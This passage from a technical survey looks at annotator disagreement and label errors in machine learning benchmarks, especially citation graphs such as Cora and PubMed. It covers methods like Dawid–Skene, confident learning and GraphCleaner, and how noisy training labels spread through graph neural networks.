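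The reversal occurs because B and C agree with each other on only 12 of the 20 papers, while A agrees with each of them on 14. If B and C were both right 80% of the time and erred independently, they should agree on about 68% of the papers, but they agree on 60%. The model fits this lower agreement by reducing its accuracy estimates for both raters. With only 20 papers, the reversal depends on a handful of labels. If the ten dissents had been spread evenly over the three raters, the majority would have won on every paper.

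A classifier's score also depends on the reference. Suppose a GNN predicts the majority label for all 20 papers. Its accuracy against the majority vote is 100%. If each prediction is instead scored by the share of raters who chose that class, the GNN scores 83%, the highest score possible. Under the final Dawid–Skene probabilities, its expected accuracy is about 90%, while a GNN that instead predicted A's label on the two papers where A was outvoted would reach 95%.

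### Keeping the whole distribution of votes

The vote shares in this example are soft labels, so each item's target is a distribution over classes rather than a single class. They preserve the difference between a paper with unanimous votes and a contested one. They don't correct for bad raters, because every vote counts equally.

Soft labels also need more raters than researchers usually have. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) notes that, according to earlier studies, three to ten raters are enough to find the most common label, but argues that this is far too few to estimate the distribution of opinion. Suppose 60% of all competent raters would file a paper under type 2 and 40% under type 1. Three randomly chosen raters would all agree on 28% of such papers, making them look like clear cases. Even with five raters, the standard error of the vote share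 would be 22 percentage points.

Averages can hide disagreement as well. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give the example of a joke about Donald Trump and fake news that six people rated for offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 2. Three chose 0 and three chose 2, so the average is 1, "maybe offensive", which nobody chose. They propose an opposition index,

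$$2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

where the three terms are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. It is 1 for the joke and would be 0 if all six people had chosen "maybe".

Zhang and Çöltekin also trained models to predict from a text how much its raters would disagree. Across three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language, the rank correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was only about 0.3 to 0.45. These predictions are therefore a poor substitute for asking more people to rate each text.

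Another option is to learn each rater's labels separately. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out that majority voting can make labels inconsistent, since two posts with the same phrase may get opposite labels if different people rated them. They trained a language model with a shared text representation and a separate output for each annotator, 18 for a hate speech dataset and 82 for a dataset of emotions, then took the majority vote of the predicted labels. This did as well as or better than training on majority labels in all seven tasks, and the spread of the predicted votes matched real disagreement better than the usual measures of model uncertainty. They still measured accuracy against majority labels, so the comparison can't show whether those labels were the right target.

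### When raters disagree for a reason

Dawid–Skene treats disagreement as error. If database researchers would file a borderline paper under databases and machine learning researchers would file it under machine learning, the model counts one group as mistaken. The group that disagrees more often with the rest gets higher estimated error rates and less weight. The estimates can also mislead when raters share a misconception. If raters B and C agree on 18 of 20 papers and each agrees with rater A on 14, the model would estimate that B and C are right 95% of the time and A 72%, even if A is an expert and B and C learned the same wrong rule.

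*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) still estimates how reliable each rater is but allows each group of raters to have a different true label. The model assumes that a rater who is paying attention gives their group's label, and that one who isn't picks a label from personal habit, regardless of the item. An unusual label that other members of the group also choose is therefore evidence of a real difference between groups, while one chosen by a single member looks more like carelessness.

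Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. They simulated 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five ratings each. They varied the share of items on which the groups held different opinions and the share of careless ratings, and compared NUTMEG with majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related models. All the methods recovered the majority group's labels well. As the groups differed on more items, the five older methods got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of the raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the most similar older model.

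These tests favour NUTMEG because the simulated raters behaved as its model assumes, with everyone in a group sharing one opinion. The method also needs many ratings per item when a group is small. Five ratings per item gave 92% accuracy for a group with 30% of the raters, but a group with 10% would have needed more than 15. With only five random raters, about 59% of items would have no rater from the smaller group.

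Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with raters grouped by gender, age, race or education. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted the groups' politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes or on the raw ratings. For offensiveness there was no significant difference, perhaps because demographic groups don't explain much of the disagreement there. NUTMEG also requires some way to group the raters, which a benchmark with anonymous labels may not provide.

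Chew and colleagues address a more basic question, whether a task has one shared truth at all. They used *VariErr NLI*, in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or is neutral, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. Chew and colleagues then estimated how much these judgements varied with the item, the judge, the labeller, and the pairing of judge and labeller. If nearly all the variation came from the items, the annotators would probably share one standard and find the same cases hard. Stable differences between labellers, or between pairings of judge and labeller, would suggest that several standards coexist.

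The estimated variances were 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairings. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual standards describe the task better than one shared truth. They also found that annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, although the odds of a label differing from the consensus were about nine times as high on those items. They measured ambiguity from the annotations, so part of the second result follows from the way they measured it.

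The evidence for separate standards is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Chew and colleagues' criterion was that the variances for labellers and pairings should be much larger than the variance for items, but both are much smaller. The large variance for judges shows that some people were stricter than others, but it rests on only four people. As Chew and colleagues acknowledge, two annotators can also agree consistently because they use the same shortcut. The test is still useful for deciding how to spend money on labels, since clearer instructions may help if the items cause most of the disagreement, while collecting and keeping raters' separate labels makes more sense if they differ in stable ways.

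### How scores change when the disagreement stays in

Lionetti and colleagues tested whether keeping raters' disagreement in the labels would change the ranking of models. They used chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions that several people had rated. Four image networks, pretrained on everyday photographs, converted the images into features, and a simple classifier used these to predict whether each finding was present. Lionetti and colleagues then scored the same predictions twice, once against yes-or-no labels derived from the ratings and once against the average ratings.

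One of their scores is AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In the soft version, an image that 60% of raters call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. Suppose all raters call image X positive, 60% call Y positive and none call Z positive. A majority vote makes X and Y positive, so the rankings X, Y, Z and Y, X, Z both have a perfect AUROC of 1. The soft AUROC is 0.89 for the first and 0.71 for the second, because the second puts a doubtful case above a clear one. Even the best ranking has a soft AUROC below 1, so ordinary and soft scores aren't on the same scale.

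The rankings often changed under the soft score. For collapsed lungs in a Vietnamese X-ray dataset with three raters per image, EfficientNet had the highest AUROC, at 0.958, compared with 0.928 for VGG-16. On the soft score, VGG-16 was ahead of EfficientNet, 0.924 to 0.903. For enlarged hearts in the same dataset, the order of all four networks stayed the same.

Lionetti and colleagues also rescored ten models from the leaderboard of CheXpert, a chest X-ray benchmark with eight ratings per test image. For enlarged hearts, the leader fell from first to sixth place, but the soft AUROCs of all ten models were between 0.822 and 0.836, and the former leader was only 0.004 behind the new one. This suggests that the ordinary leaderboard ranked models that were nearly tied.

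The researchers also resampled each image's ratings 1,000 times, as if other people had rated it, and ranked the models each time. The soft version of average precision, a score that emphasizes the images a model ranks highest, gave significantly more stable rankings in eight of nine tasks. The soft version of AUROC did so in three of nine. A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct, and the study had no independent record of who was actually ill. It therefore shows that the choice of reference matters, but not that the models that ranked highest on the soft scores are better at diagnosis.

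### One rater who changed most labels

All of these methods treat a rater's label as that person's opinion. Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, tested how stable such an opinion is, using webcam images of Mount Fuji that raters labelled by the mountain's visibility as Perfect, Clear, Cloudy or Obscured. One of the researchers labelled a reference set in May 2025 and relabelled 232 of those images in August. The exact label changed on 54% of them.

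Some of these changes may be less serious than they sound. Only 161 of the 232 images got one of the four visibility classes both times, and the other 71 may include images that the annotator later considered unusable. Even if all 71 count as changes, about a third of the 161 must still have changed class. Most of those changes were small, since 94% of the 161 images stayed within one class of the original label. When the researchers merged the classes into Good (Perfect or Clear) and Poor (Cloudy or Obscured), 89% stayed in the same group.

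Other people disagreed with the reference in the same way. In 2026, 22 labellers, most of them paid students, contributed 23,894 labels. On the reference images, their votes matched the exact class 49.1% of the time and the Good or Poor grouping 90.2%. The median kappa between pairs of labellers was 0.31. The main difficulty was telling Cloudy from Obscured. When the reference label was Cloudy, 59% of votes were for Obscured and only 21% for Cloudy, although the written rules distinguished "substantial cloud overlap" from a mountain that is mostly or completely hidden.

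These boundaries affect models' scores. Bible and colleagues trained one classifier on 6,147 labels from a single annotator and another on the same number from the crowd. On 3,720 separate images, each with one crowd label, their exact accuracies were 62.7% and 66.2%. The training images also differed, so the gap may not be due to label quality alone. And because the test labels came from the crowd, the first model lost points wherever it had learned the single annotator's boundaries, whether or not those were worse. On the Good or Poor decision, where the annotator and the crowd mostly agree, the crowd-trained model was still three points ahead.

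Bible and colleagues' best model, trained on 14,049 labels, had an exact accuracy of 71.0 ± 0.2% over five training runs. As with GNN scores, the ± leaves out any error in the test labels. The same model had 89.7% accuracy on Good or Poor, and 96.8% of its predictions were within one class of the label. They report all three figures, which gives readers much more information than exact accuracy alone. A citation benchmark could similarly report accuracy for broad research fields as well as narrow ones.

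### Graph benchmarks have almost no repeated human ratings

These studies concern images and text, and none used a graph neural network. No widely used node classification benchmark appears to publish separate labels from several human raters, so the size of the effect on GNN rankings is unknown.

*TeachPro* (2026) used a graph-based model to assess teaching from students' comments. Two trained annotators independently scored each comment on five aspects of teaching, but the paper describes the final dataset as comments each paired with one set of five ratings, which suggests that the two annotators' scores were merged. After every 50 comments, the annotators also scored a set of standard examples to stay consistent. This is good practice, but it can raise agreement between annotators without improving the standard they apply.

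*Crowdsourced Homophily Ties Based Graph Annotation Via Large Language Model* (2025) uses repeated answers from a language model in place of human raters. For a paper in the Cora citation graph, it builds up to eight prompts, each containing the paper's text and a different selection of its neighbours' texts, and the model chooses a class for each prompt. Differences between the answers show how much the label depends on the context in the prompt. They are a poor measure of human disagreement, because the same model error can appear in all eight answers, and Dawid–Skene would treat that agreement as strong evidence for the label.

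Researchers could get repeated ratings for a graph benchmark by relabelling only a sample of it. Kappa and Dawid–Skene use only the labels, so they work the same way whether or not the classifier is a GNN. If two new raters labelled 500 randomly chosen test papers and disagreed on 14%, the 95% margin of error would be about three points. If every paper has one true class, the raters' average error rate would then be at least 7%, give or take 1.5 points. Comparing their labels with the recorded ones would show how often the benchmark differs from the new ratings.

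The raters would also need clear instructions on whether to look at a paper's references. A rater who classifies a paper by what it cites uses the same evidence as a GNN, so high agreement between the raters would not reveal the mistakes they share with the GNN.

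## Audits of published benchmark labels

Kappa and the Dawid–Skene model need several labels per item, but the popular citation graphs have only one. Researchers who audit such datasets use a trained classifier in place of a second rater, then ask people to check the items where its prediction conflicts with the recorded label. This takes far less work than relabelling everything, but the classifier makes many mistakes and was trained on the same labels it is used to check.

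### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, combined several earlier ideas into a method for finding items whose labels may be wrong. The method uses the recorded labels and a model's probability for every class for each item. The model must not have trained on the item it predicts, so they split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, and repeat until every item has a prediction.

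Suppose an auditor applies the method to 1,000 papers like those in PubMed.

1. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over the papers recorded in it. These averages are the thresholds. Say they are 0.70 for induced, 0.60 for type 1 and 0.40 for type 2.
2. Count a paper as truly belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins. If it reaches none, leave the paper out.
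3. Scale up each row of the resulting table so that it adds up to the number of papers with that recorded label.

The model gives one paper labelled type 1 a probability of 0.52 for type 1, 0.43 for type 2 and 0.05 for the remaining type. Because 0.52 is below the threshold for type 1 and 0.43 is above the threshold for type 2, the method counts it as a type 2 paper with a wrong label. The thresholds correct for a model that is generally more confident about some types than others.

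| Recorded label | Papers | Counted as induced | Counted as type 1 | Counted as type 2 | Scaled counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induced | 200 | 90 | 4 | 6 | 180, 8, 12 |
| Type 1 | 400 | 0 | 240 | 60 | 0, 320, 80 |
| Type 2 | 400 | 5 | 15 | 230 | 8, 24, 368 |

The scaled counts imply that 132 of the 1,000 papers are recorded in the wrong class, an estimated noise rate of 13.2%. The same counts give the transition matrix. An estimated 12 + 80 + 368 = 460 papers are truly type 2, and 80 of them are recorded as type 1, so the chance of that error is 80/460, or 17%. The chance of the opposite error is 24/352, or 7%.

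The default version flags the 90 papers that step 2 counted in a different class. Another version uses the scaled counts to set how many papers to flag, starting with those where the suspected class has the largest lead over the recorded one.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the noise is class-conditional, the correct label is the most likely one for every class, and the model's probabilities are close enough to their ideal values. In their example, a photo of a dog is labeled "fox", the ideal probability for "dog" is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8. The method misses the error if the model underestimates that probability by more than 0.1.

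Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that a neural network's probabilities are a poor measure of its uncertainty. They instead measured uncertainty by repeating predictions with random parts of the network switched off, and found injected label errors more accurately on four image datasets.

Better probabilities don't help find label errors when the model has learned the raters' mistakes. If raters put every paper on some topic in the wrong class, the model will probably do the same, and there will be no conflict between prediction and label to flag.

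### Ten test sets and their model rankings

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten popular image, text and audio datasets, none of them graphs. They showed each flagged item to five crowdworkers, along with its recorded label and the model's suggested label, and asked whether the item belonged to one, both or neither. They counted the recorded label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. For two very large datasets, they checked only a sample of the flagged items.

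On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors, and at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The share of wrong labels ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the workers confirmed only 54 of the 275 errors that confident learning flagged. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors confident learning flags on CIFAR-10 don't match those that people recognise.

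A confirmed error didn't always have an obvious correction. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the workers agreed on the suggested class for only 1,428. They chose both the original and suggested classes for 597 and neither for 293, and had no majority for the rest. They could also agree on a wrong correction, as when they relabelled a photograph from "tick" to "scorpion" although it showed a camel spider, which is neither. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling can miss errors and add new ones.

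The 3.3% is a minimum because nobody had checked the items that the method didn't flag. To see how many errors it missed, experts reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, spending 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' five seconds. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that nearly 20% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, compared with 6% in the original audit.

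Much of that 20% comes from ambiguous labels. In more than half of the errors among unflagged images, the experts thought both classes applied. Counting only the cases where they preferred the suggested class gives a rate of about 5%. The error rate an audit reports can therefore depend more on how it treats items with two valid labels than on the detection method.

Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the whole test set, but it nearly reversed the ranking on the 1,428 images whose labels could be corrected. On those images, NASNet-large fell from first, with 19.6% accuracy on the recorded labels, to 29th, with 66.3% on the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last, with 6.5%, to first, with 82.4%. This suggests that large models are better at learning the raters' systematic mistakes.

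The way the images were selected may explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 determined which images to flag and which corrections to suggest, and this favours models that make similar predictions. One version of ResNet-50 ranked second on the corrected labels, but another ranked 28th. Northcutt and colleagues also found a reversal on CIFAR-10, but with only 18 correctable images, so that result is weak evidence.

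A simulation removed correctly labelled images at random to estimate when the reversal would affect a whole test set. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels once the share of correctable images rose from 2.9% to about 9%. But the simulation assumes that a noisier dataset would contain more errors of the same kind.

### GraphCleaner: using the neighbours

Confident learning can use a GNN's probabilities, but it doesn't look directly at the labels of a node's neighbours. Li, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *GraphCleaner*, added this information. Their method trains a detector on errors that it creates itself:

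1. Train a GNN on the training nodes. Apply it to the validation nodes and use the thresholds and counts from confident learning to estimate a transition matrix.
2. Choose half of the validation nodes at random and change their labels according to this matrix. If type 2 papers mostly end up as type 1, most of the synthetic errors on type 2 papers will do so too.
3. For each validation node, calculate how well its label agrees with the GNN's prediction for that node, with its neighbours' labels and with the GNN's predictions for those neighbours. Do the same for nodes further away.
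4. Train a small neural network to tell the changed labels from the unchanged ones by these agreement scores, and apply it to the test nodes.

Suppose a paper labelled type 1 has four neighbours, and all five papers have four links each, so every neighbour gets the same weight. The GNN gives the paper a 90% probability of being type 1, three of its neighbours are labelled type 1, and the GNN's average probability of type 1 for the neighbours is 80%, so the agreement scores are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.80. If step 2 changes the paper's label to type 2, the scores might fall to 0.08, 0.25 and 0.15.

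Half of the detector's training examples have wrong labels, but errors are much rarer in a real dataset. Li and colleagues therefore flag a node only if the detector's score is above 0.97.

They tested the method by injecting errors into six graphs at three noise rates, using uniform and pair noise. The table shows F1 scores for finding the injected errors in the easiest setting and one of the hardest.

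| Graph | GraphCleaner, 10% uniform | Confident learning, 10% uniform | GraphCleaner, 2.5% pair | Confident learning, 2.5% pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 0.790 | 0.560 | 0.502 | 0.411 |
| CiteSeer | 0.560 | 0.432 | 0.214 | 0.162 |
| PubMed | 0.616 | 0.447 | 0.334 | 0.225 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.760 | 0.303 | 0.365 | 0.083 |

Across all settings, GraphCleaner's F1 averaged 0.14 higher than its closest competitor's. When errors were rare, which is probably the realistic case, it still missed many of them or raised many false alarms. In all six PubMed settings, AUM, which tracks how confident the model is in each label during training, put more of the injected errors at the top of its list of suspect nodes than GraphCleaner did.

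A version that used only the neighbours' labels did about as well on Cora as the full method. The transition matrix mattered more for pair noise. On a graph of Amazon computer products, F1 fell from 0.778 to 0.474 when the synthetic errors were generated without the matrix.

Tests with injected errors use noise that depends only on the class, while real noise probably depends on the individual example. They also treat the original labels as correct, so a detector loses points when it finds a genuine mistake in them.

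### Checking the 30 most suspicious papers

Li and colleagues then ran GraphCleaner on the original labels of PubMed, Cora, CiteSeer and ogbn-arxiv. They read the 30 papers with the highest scores in each graph and sorted them into five categories, from "clear mislabel" to "clear non-mislabel". About 47 of the 120 papers (39%) were likely or clear mislabels, and PubMed had the largest share.

Some of the mistakes are obvious. PubMed labels a study of severe hypoglycaemia in children with insulin-dependent diabetes as type 2, but "insulin-dependent diabetes" is an older name for type 1. CiteSeer, another citation graph, labels a paper on taking handwritten notes in virtual reality as databases.

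The 39% comes from the papers that the detector scored as most suspicious, so it doesn't estimate how many labels in these graphs are wrong. The ImageNet experts also checked randomly chosen unflagged images, but Li and colleagues didn't report a similar check of papers with low scores. They judged the labels themselves, knowing that the detector had flagged each paper, and they acknowledge that some judgements were subjective. For clearly mislabelled papers, the GNN's suggested replacement was correct in 75% of cases on Cora, 100% on CiteSeer and 67% on ogbn-arxiv.

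### The 6.91% estimate for PubMed

The best-known result of the study is that at least 6.91% of PubMed is mislabelled or ambiguous. This number doesn't come from the detector. PubMed's classes correspond to three MeSH terms, which are subject headings that indexers assign to medical papers. Li and colleagues looked up the current terms for all 19,717 papers:

| Diabetes terms assigned | Papers |
| --- | --- |
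| None | 71 |
| One | 18,351 |
| Two | 1,256 |
| Three | 39 |

In total, 1,366 papers (about 6.9%) have no term, two terms or three terms. When a paper had several terms, the dataset's creators kept the first alphabetically. A paper about both type 1 and type 2 diabetes is therefore always labelled "type 1", even if it is mostly about type 2.

Most of these labels are ambiguous rather than wrong. For 1,295 of the papers, the recorded label is one of several that the indexers considered appropriate. The other 71, only 0.4% of the dataset, no longer have any of the three terms because the indexers' terms changed over time. The 6.91% does not include genuine errors like the one about children with diabetes, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

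### What the higher score means

Li and colleagues trained a GCN whose accuracy was 86.71% on the full test set and 89.11% when they left out the 1,366 papers. If these papers make up the same share of the test set as of the whole graph, the GCN's accuracy on them was about 54%.

This kind of experiment can be circular. A detector that flags conflicts between a node's label, its neighbours and a GNN's prediction will also flag nodes where the label is right and the GNN is wrong. Dropping those nodes would raise the GNN's score even if the dataset had no label errors. The 89.11% result avoids this problem because MeSH terms, not the GCN's predictions, determined which papers to drop.

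But papers about several kinds of diabetes may also be harder to classify, and dropping hard cases raises a score too. If the GCN always chose one of the terms that the indexers had assigned, its 54% is mostly an effect of the alphabetical rule, and its accuracy on the full test set should be almost 90%. If it often chose a class that the indexers hadn't assigned, dropping the papers hid real mistakes. Researchers could check this with PubMedMulti, a version of the dataset that Li and colleagues released with all the terms, by accepting any of a paper's assigned terms as correct. Li and colleagues reported only the accuracy before and after removal.

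They also note that the best published scores on PubMed are close to 90% and suggest that label noise could explain a significant part of the remaining errors. The 1,366 papers account for about 3 of the 13 percentage points between their GCN's score and 100%. The rest must come from the GCN's own mistakes or from label errors that the MeSH terms don't reveal.

PubMedCleaned, a second version of the dataset, leaves out the same papers and also corrects the mislabels that Li and colleagues detected. It carries a bigger risk of circularity because GraphCleaner takes its suggested corrections from the GNN's predictions. If 20 of 1,000 test labels change to what a GNN predicted, that GNN's score rises by two points whether or not the changes are right. Other GNNs that use the same citations would probably gain as well, while a model that uses only the text might not. Corrections would be fairer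 if they came from people who can't see the GNN's predictions.

### When neighbours give the wrong signal

GraphCleaner assumes that a wrong label usually conflicts with the labels around it. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) tested this on citation graphs by comparing labels from a language model with the recorded labels. On CiteSeer, average agreement with neighbours was 79% for correctly labelled papers and 25% for mislabelled ones. The gap was smaller on Cora (69% and 43%) and PubMed (87% and 67%).

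The signal can also fail completely for a group of papers. In one cluster on Cora, 96% of the papers belonged to the same class, but the language model assigned that class to none of them. Because it made the same mistake throughout the cluster, the wrong labels agreed almost perfectly.

Kim and colleagues compared several ways of detecting label errors in BeGIN, their benchmark of ten graphs, again using labels from a language model. They measured detection by AUROC, which is 50% for random guessing. The first method uses the training loss, a measure of how poorly the model fits each label, because models tend to fit correct labels sooner. For GraphSAGE, a GNN that treats a node's own features separately from its neighbours', the loss averaged over all of training gave a mean AUROC of 59.8% across the ten graphs. The loss at the best moment in training gave 74.5%, but finding that moment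 requires knowing which labels are wrong.

Even detectors trained on data showing which labels were wrong for 80% of the nodes reached an average AUROC of at most 76.5%. The best was a simple neural network that ignores the edges. The GCN averaged only 68.9%, and its 51.5% on the heterophilic Texas graph was barely better than guessing. An auditor of a real benchmark would have far less information than was used to train these detectors.

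On Washington, another heterophilic graph of web pages, mislabelled nodes agreed with their neighbours more, not less, than correctly labelled ones did. This is plausible because a student's page may link mainly to course pages, and a rater who wrongly labels it "course" then makes it match its neighbours. On such a graph, an auditor who flagged nodes that disagree with their neighbours would mostly flag correct labels.

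GraphCleaner doesn't assume whether a wrong label will match the labels of neighboring nodes. Its detector learns this from examples of wrong labels. But GraphCleaner creates those examples by changing labels according to class alone, so the detector might not learn the pattern of real errors on a heterophilic graph. Li and colleagues tested GraphCleaner only on citation and co-purchase graphs, which have high homophily.

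### Reviewing every label

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviews all 400,000 scanned pages in the standard benchmark for classifying documents, without relying on a detector. The pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies and belong to 16 types, such as letters, invoices and résumés. The original dataset had no written definitions of these types, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. By those definitions, about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Most of the pages wrongly labelled as letters were memos.

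The best published accuracy on this benchmark is 98.8%. If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong, a model with that score must match the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the test documents, or nearly nine in ten of the mislabelled ones. This may be partly because 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Confident learning would probably miss the label errors that the model repeats.

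In an earlier study, Larson and Leach estimated an error rate of 8.1% from a sample of 1,000 training documents of each type. The comparable figure from the full review was 9.0%, and the difference is larger than sampling error would explain. They suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline cases and notice patterns that a sample hides, such as press releases filed under both "news article" and "presentation". A sample of 500 papers from a citation graph might therefore slightly underestimate the error rate, but would still be much better than no estimate.

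No comparable review of a graph benchmark seems to exist, and GraphCleaner appears to be the only published audit of the popular citation graphs. The smaller graphs would take relatively little work to check. At the 67 seconds per label that the ImageNet experts needed, one person could check the 2,708 papers in Cora in about 50 hours and PubMed in about 370, while ogbn-arxiv would take more than 3,000. Abstracts probably take longer to judge than photographs, so these estimates are likely too low.

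## Theory: how a wrong training label spreads through a graph

Label errors affect training as well as testing, because the same people or rules usually label both sets of nodes. In label propagation, an older method, wrong labels literally travel along the edges of the graph. They spread less directly in a standard GNN, although researchers often describe the damage in the same way. For example, Dai, Aggarwal and Wang (2021) argue in *NRGNN* that wrong labels spread through message passing to the unlabelled neighbours of a mislabelled node.

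### Labels enter a GNN through the loss

The GCN formula contains representations, degrees and weights, but no labels. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning on Graphs under Label Noise*, write out the two parts of the process separately. Message passing combines features along the edges, and the loss then compares the predictions with the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log q_i[y_i]$$

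The sum runs over the *n* labelled nodes, and $q_i[y_i]$ is the probability that the model gives to node *i*'s recorded class. A wrong label changes one term of this sum, and training then adjusts the weights to make the wrong class more likely at that node. Every node uses the same weights, so the change can reach a paper that has no chain of citations to the mislabelled one. (Some GNN variants add training labels to the input. In those, a wrong label does travel along the edges.)

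Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved a theorem that shows which nodes a wrong label affects most. Suppose training has converged and includes a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights of the last layer. With the usual loss, the network's score for class *c* at node *t* is then

$$\text{score}_c(t) = \frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_{i} (y_{ic} - q_{ic})\,(f_i \cdot f_t)$$

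Here $y_{ic}$ is 1 if node *i* has label *c* and 0 otherwise, $q_{ic}$ is the predicted probability that node *i* has label *c*, and $f_i \cdot f_t$ measures how similar the representations of nodes *i* and *t* are just before the last layer's weights are applied. In a GCN, those representations already include information from each node's neighbours.

If a type 2 paper is wrongly labelled type 1, the model might give it a probability of 0.3 for type 1 and 0.6 for type 2. Ignoring a constant factor, training on this label adds 0.7 times the similarity between this paper and another to the other paper's type 1 score, and subtracts 0.6 times the similarity from its type 2 score. The changes are +1.4 and −1.2 for a paper with a similarity of 2, and +0.07 and −0.06 for one with a similarity of 0.1. Two papers that cite the same work can have very similar representations without citing each other,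 so the most affected paper need not be a neighbour of the mislabelled one.

Kipf and Welling penalized only the first layer's weights, so the formula describes their GCN only approximately. A related measure, the neural tangent kernel, covers all layers. It compares two nodes by how similarly their outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One training step on a mislabelled node changes another node's output roughly in proportion to the kernel's value for the two nodes.

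In *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks*, Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked this kernel while training GCNs on synthetic versions of Cora with different levels of homophily. At every level, the kernel came to match the graph's edges more closely during training. If this holds for other graphs, a wrong label increasingly affects linked nodes as training continues, even where linked nodes rarely share a class.

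### How the wrong label then reaches the neighbours

Message passing can spread part of the error to neighbouring nodes when the model makes predictions. A GCN's last layer averages scores over a node's neighbours. If the weights fit a wrong label, the mislabelled node's score leans towards the wrong class, and its neighbours include that score in their averages.

Dai and colleagues used this mechanism to prove that linking an unlabelled node to more labelled nodes with similar features raises the average probability of its true class, assuming that similar nodes share a class and enough of the labels are correct. For example, if the average score for the true class is 0.9 among neighbours labelled with that class, 0.6 among unlabelled neighbours and 0.1 among neighbours with another label, the share of correct labels must exceed (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 62.5%.

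One experiment tested this idea on the Cora citation graph with 30% wrong labels. A GCN was trained on the original graph, and links were added only for prediction. Links to similar labelled papers raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.5%, while links between unlabelled papers barely changed it (65.8%). Since the extra links played no part in training, the gain must have come through the edges during prediction. Wrong labels do spread through the graph, but only after the weights have fitted them, and correct labels spread the same way.

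### Label propagation passes the labels themselves

Label propagation has no weights to train. Wang and Leskovec (2020), in *Unifying Graph Convolutional Neural Networks and Label Propagation*, set the two methods side by side:

$$\text{Label propagation: } Y^{\text{new}} = D^{-1}A\,Y \qquad \text{GCN: } X^{\text{new}} = \sigma(D^{-1}A\,X\,W)$$

Multiplying by $D^{-1}A$ replaces each node's row with the average of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The rows contain features in a GCN (*X*) and class shares in label propagation (*Y*). The class shares start as the recorded label for labelled nodes and as zeros for the rest. After each round, label propagation resets the labelled nodes to their recorded labels.

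Suppose an unlabelled paper has three labelled neighbours, two correctly marked type 2 and one wrongly marked type 1. After one round, its shares are 0.25 for type 1 and 0.5 for type 2, and they settle at one third and two thirds. The paper gets the right class, but the reset also makes the mislabelled neighbour pass on its wrong label at full strength in every round.

Wang and Leskovec also proved that, on average, if a node's label strongly influences another node in label propagation, its features strongly influence a GCN's output for that other node. The proof doesn't cover how training labels affect the GCN's weights, so it can't show that wrong labels have similar effects in both methods.

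### Why a majority can outvote an error

In this example, a graph has two classes, and all of a paper's neighbours share its class. Each neighbour's label has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. With one labelled neighbour, copying that neighbour's label gives the wrong class 30% of the time. With three, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time, which is the chance that all three labels are wrong (0.3³ = 0.027) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189). With nine, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time.

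In *LEGNN*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2024) give the general formula and state that the vote beats a single label whenever the error rate is at most one half. But their formula counts ties as errors, which makes the claim fail for small even numbers of neighbours. When 30% of labels are wrong, the formula gives the vote an error rate of 51% with two neighbours and 35% with four. If a coin decides ties, the rates are 30% and 22%, so two neighbours are no better than one.

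Minimising a GNN's training loss can have an effect similar to a majority vote among nodes with similar representations, although the GNN doesn't count its neighbours' labels. If ten training papers have nearly identical representations, and seven are correctly labelled type 2 while three are wrongly labelled type 1, the loss is lowest when the model gives type 2 a probability of 70% for all ten. It then predicts type 2 even for the three mislabelled papers.

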